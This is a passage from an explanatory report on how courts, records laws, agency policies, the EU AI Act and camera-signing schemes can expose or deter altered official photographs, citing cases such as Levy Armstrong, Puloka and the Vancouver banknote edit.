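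A request cannot recover a file that an institution has destroyed. In the Epstein case, Congress passed a law in November 2025 ordering the Justice Department to publish its files. Requests would probably achieve least in the Shoeib case, because Israel's freedom-of-information law excludes the military's intelligence branch and allows refusals on security grounds.

### Court discovery

Discovery is the stage of a court case in which the parties must hand over evidence. It can yield more than a records request because a judge can penalise a party that refuses. In American criminal cases, prosecutors must also disclose evidence that favours the defendant, a duty known as the Brady rule after a 1963 Supreme Court decision.

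Levy Armstrong is a defendant in such a case, so she has powers that journalists lack. Her lawyers have already asked the court to lift her release conditions, which were stricter than those of her co-defendants, and cited the altered photograph as evidence of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith", according to Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*. They did not need the original, because Noem's version was enough to show the change. They also did not need to establish whether the editor had used AI. Raw Story calls the picture an AI deepfake, but in the passages it quotes, the lawyers call the photograph only "altered".

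Getting government records has been slower. An order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *United States of America v. Nekima Levy Armstrong* addresses motions by several co-defendants, including the journalists Don Lemon and Georgia Fort, for grand jury records and the immediate release of Brady material. The government opposed every motion. Combs (2026) reports in *Judge Orders Unredacted Discovery in Cities Church Protest Case* that Magistrate Judge Doug Micko ordered prosecutors to hand over unredacted documents by 22 May. Defence lawyers had argued that they could not prepare a case with the names of officers and witnesses blacked out. Those names might lead the defence to whoever photographed the arrest, but the dispute was not about the White House's editing.

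The picture's history could become more relevant if the defence can pursue its claim that the charges are politically motivated. In November 2026 the court began four hearings on dozens of motions, many of them to dismiss the charges against 38 protesters, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026). The charges fall under the FACE Act, a 1994 law that protects access to clinics and places of worship. Combs (2026), in *Cities Church Protest*, reports that the defence made the claim of political motivation and that prosecutors disagreed. Who ordered the edit, and why, would bear on that claim. But American courts want some evidence of improper motive before they order prosecutors to open their files on it, and the people who edited the picture may have had no part in the decision to prosecute.

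Even when a party to a lawsuit obtains the original file through discovery, the public may not see it, because judges often forbid the parties to share what they receive. Outsiders then learn only what lawyers put in public filings or show in open court.

In Canada, prosecutors must give the accused all relevant material, so those charged after the Vancouver arrests could expect to see the unaltered photographs of the cash if the case went ahead. Discovery would not have produced the original of the Trump–Xi picture, because it was not relevant to any court case.

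### Court rules on enhanced pictures

Courts can also refuse to accept an enhanced picture, which gives the party offering it a reason to keep the original. In the best-known American example, *State of Washington v. Puloka*, a trial judge in the Seattle area refused in March 2024 to let jurors see a phone video that a defence expert had enhanced with AI software from Topaz Labs. The defendant, Joshua Puloka, was accused of murdering three people in a shooting outside a bar and said he had acted in self-defence.

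The enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals, so at least 15 of every 16 pixels came from the software. Washington applies the Frye test, which requires that the relevant experts generally accept a new scientific technique. A forensic video analyst called by the prosecution testified that his field did not accept this technique. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the video, writing that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown".

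The ruling does not bind other courts, and it restricted a defendant, not the police. Its reasoning applies equally to a prosecutor with an enhanced picture of a suspect. The jury lost little information through the exclusion, because the unenhanced video was still available.

Federal rule-makers have considered two changes. They published the first, a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. Because changes to the rules also need the Supreme Court's approval and time for Congress to object, a rule published in 2025 could take effect no earlier than December 2027. It isn't clear that the rule would cover a sharpened photograph, since it mainly targets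 software that reaches conclusions an expert would otherwise give.

The other draft, Rule 901(c), deals with fabricated evidence, but the committee kept it in reserve instead of publishing it. The party challenging an item would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that generative AI had fabricated all or part of it. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Splitting the burden this way suits official images, because outsiders can often find signs of alteration but only the institution can produce the image's history. Farid's overlay of the two arrest photographs could well support a finding of fabrication, although the challenger would still need evidence that the editor had used generative AI.

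None of the pictures in the table had to pass such a test before the public saw them. Police can post an enhanced photograph on Facebook that they could not use at trial.

### Agency policies and the EU AI Act

Forensic laboratories already keep originals and record how they process them, but the people who run an agency's social media accounts may not work under those rules. With little extra work, an agency could require them to save the original, the prompt and the output, and have a second person compare the original with the output before publication. In Vancouver, the second person might have noticed the banknotes. In Auckland, the force could have answered RNZ by sending both pictures.

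California has a comparable rule for text. Since January 2026, its police must disclose when they have used AI to write a report, keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and record who used the tool. The law doesn't cover photographs on social media, but the same approach would be no harder to apply to images.

Staff may not follow a policy, as the unlabelled guitar picture showed. A policy helps even less when the people in charge approve of the alteration, as the White House's response to the arrest photograph suggests they did.

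Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition is broad enough to include a guitar with an invented logo. The article also requires the makers of generative tools to mark the tools' output in a form that software can read.

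The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A later amendment gave companies some extra months to add machine-readable marks to tools already on the market. The marking duty exempts tools that merely assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input, and a company selling a sharpening tool might try to use this exception.

The exception for law enforcement matters more for official images. Neither duty applies where the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. A police force could argue that this covers an enhanced picture in an appeal to identify a suspect, where an invented feature can do the most harm. The argument would be weak for a publicity post about a recovered guitar, because the post is not part of an investigation. Courts have not yet settled which uses the exception covers. The Act also excludes AI systems used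 exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and lets each member state decide to what extent public authorities can be fined.

All the institutions in the table are outside the EU, so the disclosure duty would probably have changed little for them. The marking duty could have more effect abroad, because companies that sell the same tool worldwide may add the mark everywhere. If an AI tool processed the Shoeib picture and its mark survived the upload to X, the mark would have shown reporters that AI was used, but not who used it or with what prompt.

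### Signing files at capture

A camera that signs its files can provide a checkable record before anyone has a reason to dispute the picture. Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and the security-camera maker Axis offers signed video. In its defence authorisation act for 2024, the US Congress told the Pentagon to pilot provenance standards for the official photographs and video it publishes.

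The signature is reliable only if the camera is secure. In 2025 a photographer found that the multiple-exposure function on a Nikon Z6III could make the camera sign a picture that another camera had taken. Nikon suspended the service and cancelled the certificates it had issued.

A standard signature covers the whole file, so it fails if a press officer blurs a face. A redactable signature solves this problem. Suppose a camera divides a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels into 300 tiles of 200 by 200 pixels. It attaches a secret random number to each tile, hashes the two together, and signs the list of 300 hashes. To hide a face that covers four tiles, the agency publishes the other 296 with their random numbers, but only the hashes of the four hidden tiles. A reader recalculates the 296 hashes, adds the four supplied, and checks the signature on the list. If anyone has changed a single pixel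 in the visible tiles, the check fails. The random numbers stop a reader from working out what a hidden tile shows, such as a number plate, by hashing each possibility and comparing the results.

The Vancouver police could have hidden the names this way and proved that the banknotes were untouched. However, the check works only on exact pixel values, and social media platforms recompress pictures, so the police would have had to host the file on their own site.

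Signing would have helped with the arrest photograph only if the photographer's device had signed the file and the government had published that signed file. The weeping version would then have had either no valid signature or a record of the edit. For the Epstein video, a signature from the jail's recorder would not have carried over to the FBI's screen recording, but viewers would have known at once from the missing signature that "full raw" was wrong. The tank picture was probably too old, or came from too ordinary a camera, to have been signed.

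### Reasons for withholding a file

Institutions sometimes have good reasons to keep an original private. It may show a victim, a child or a bystander, or contain the coordinates of an informant's home. A full-resolution satellite picture can reveal how much detail the satellite can capture, which was Russia's stated reason for blurring the field in its MH17 pictures. During a live investigation, police may want to hold back a detail that only the culprit would know. The file may also belong to someone who supplied it in confidence.

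Outsiders can ask whether the stated reason explains the particular change. Privacy explained why Vancouver police removed the names, but it did not explain the changed numbers on the banknotes. Secrecy does not explain the split picture of Shoeib either, because the military said that no photograph of him in that uniform existed. Protecting an intelligence source is a more plausible reason for withholding the tank picture's file, but the military could perhaps have given the year without exposing anyone.

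An institution that cannot publish a file can still let someone check it. A judge hearing an American freedom-of-information case can examine the record in private. An agency can also publish the hash of the original on the day it releases an edited picture, which reveals nothing about the contents. If a court or an independent examiner later receives the file, they can use the hash to confirm that nobody has replaced it since. The hash does not show that the file was genuine when the hash was published, so it works best alongside a digital signature from the camera.

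Refusal alone is weak evidence of deception. Suppose institutions with honest pictures refuse 80% of requests for originals, and those with deceptive pictures refuse 95%. A refusal then multiplies the odds of deception by only about 1.2 (0.95/0.80), which would raise a 20% probability of deception to about 23%. If honest institutions refused only 10% of requests, the same refusal would multiply the odds by 9.5 and raise the probability to about 70%. An agency that routinely releases originals therefore makes its refusals more informative and gives the public better reason to believe the pictures it releases.
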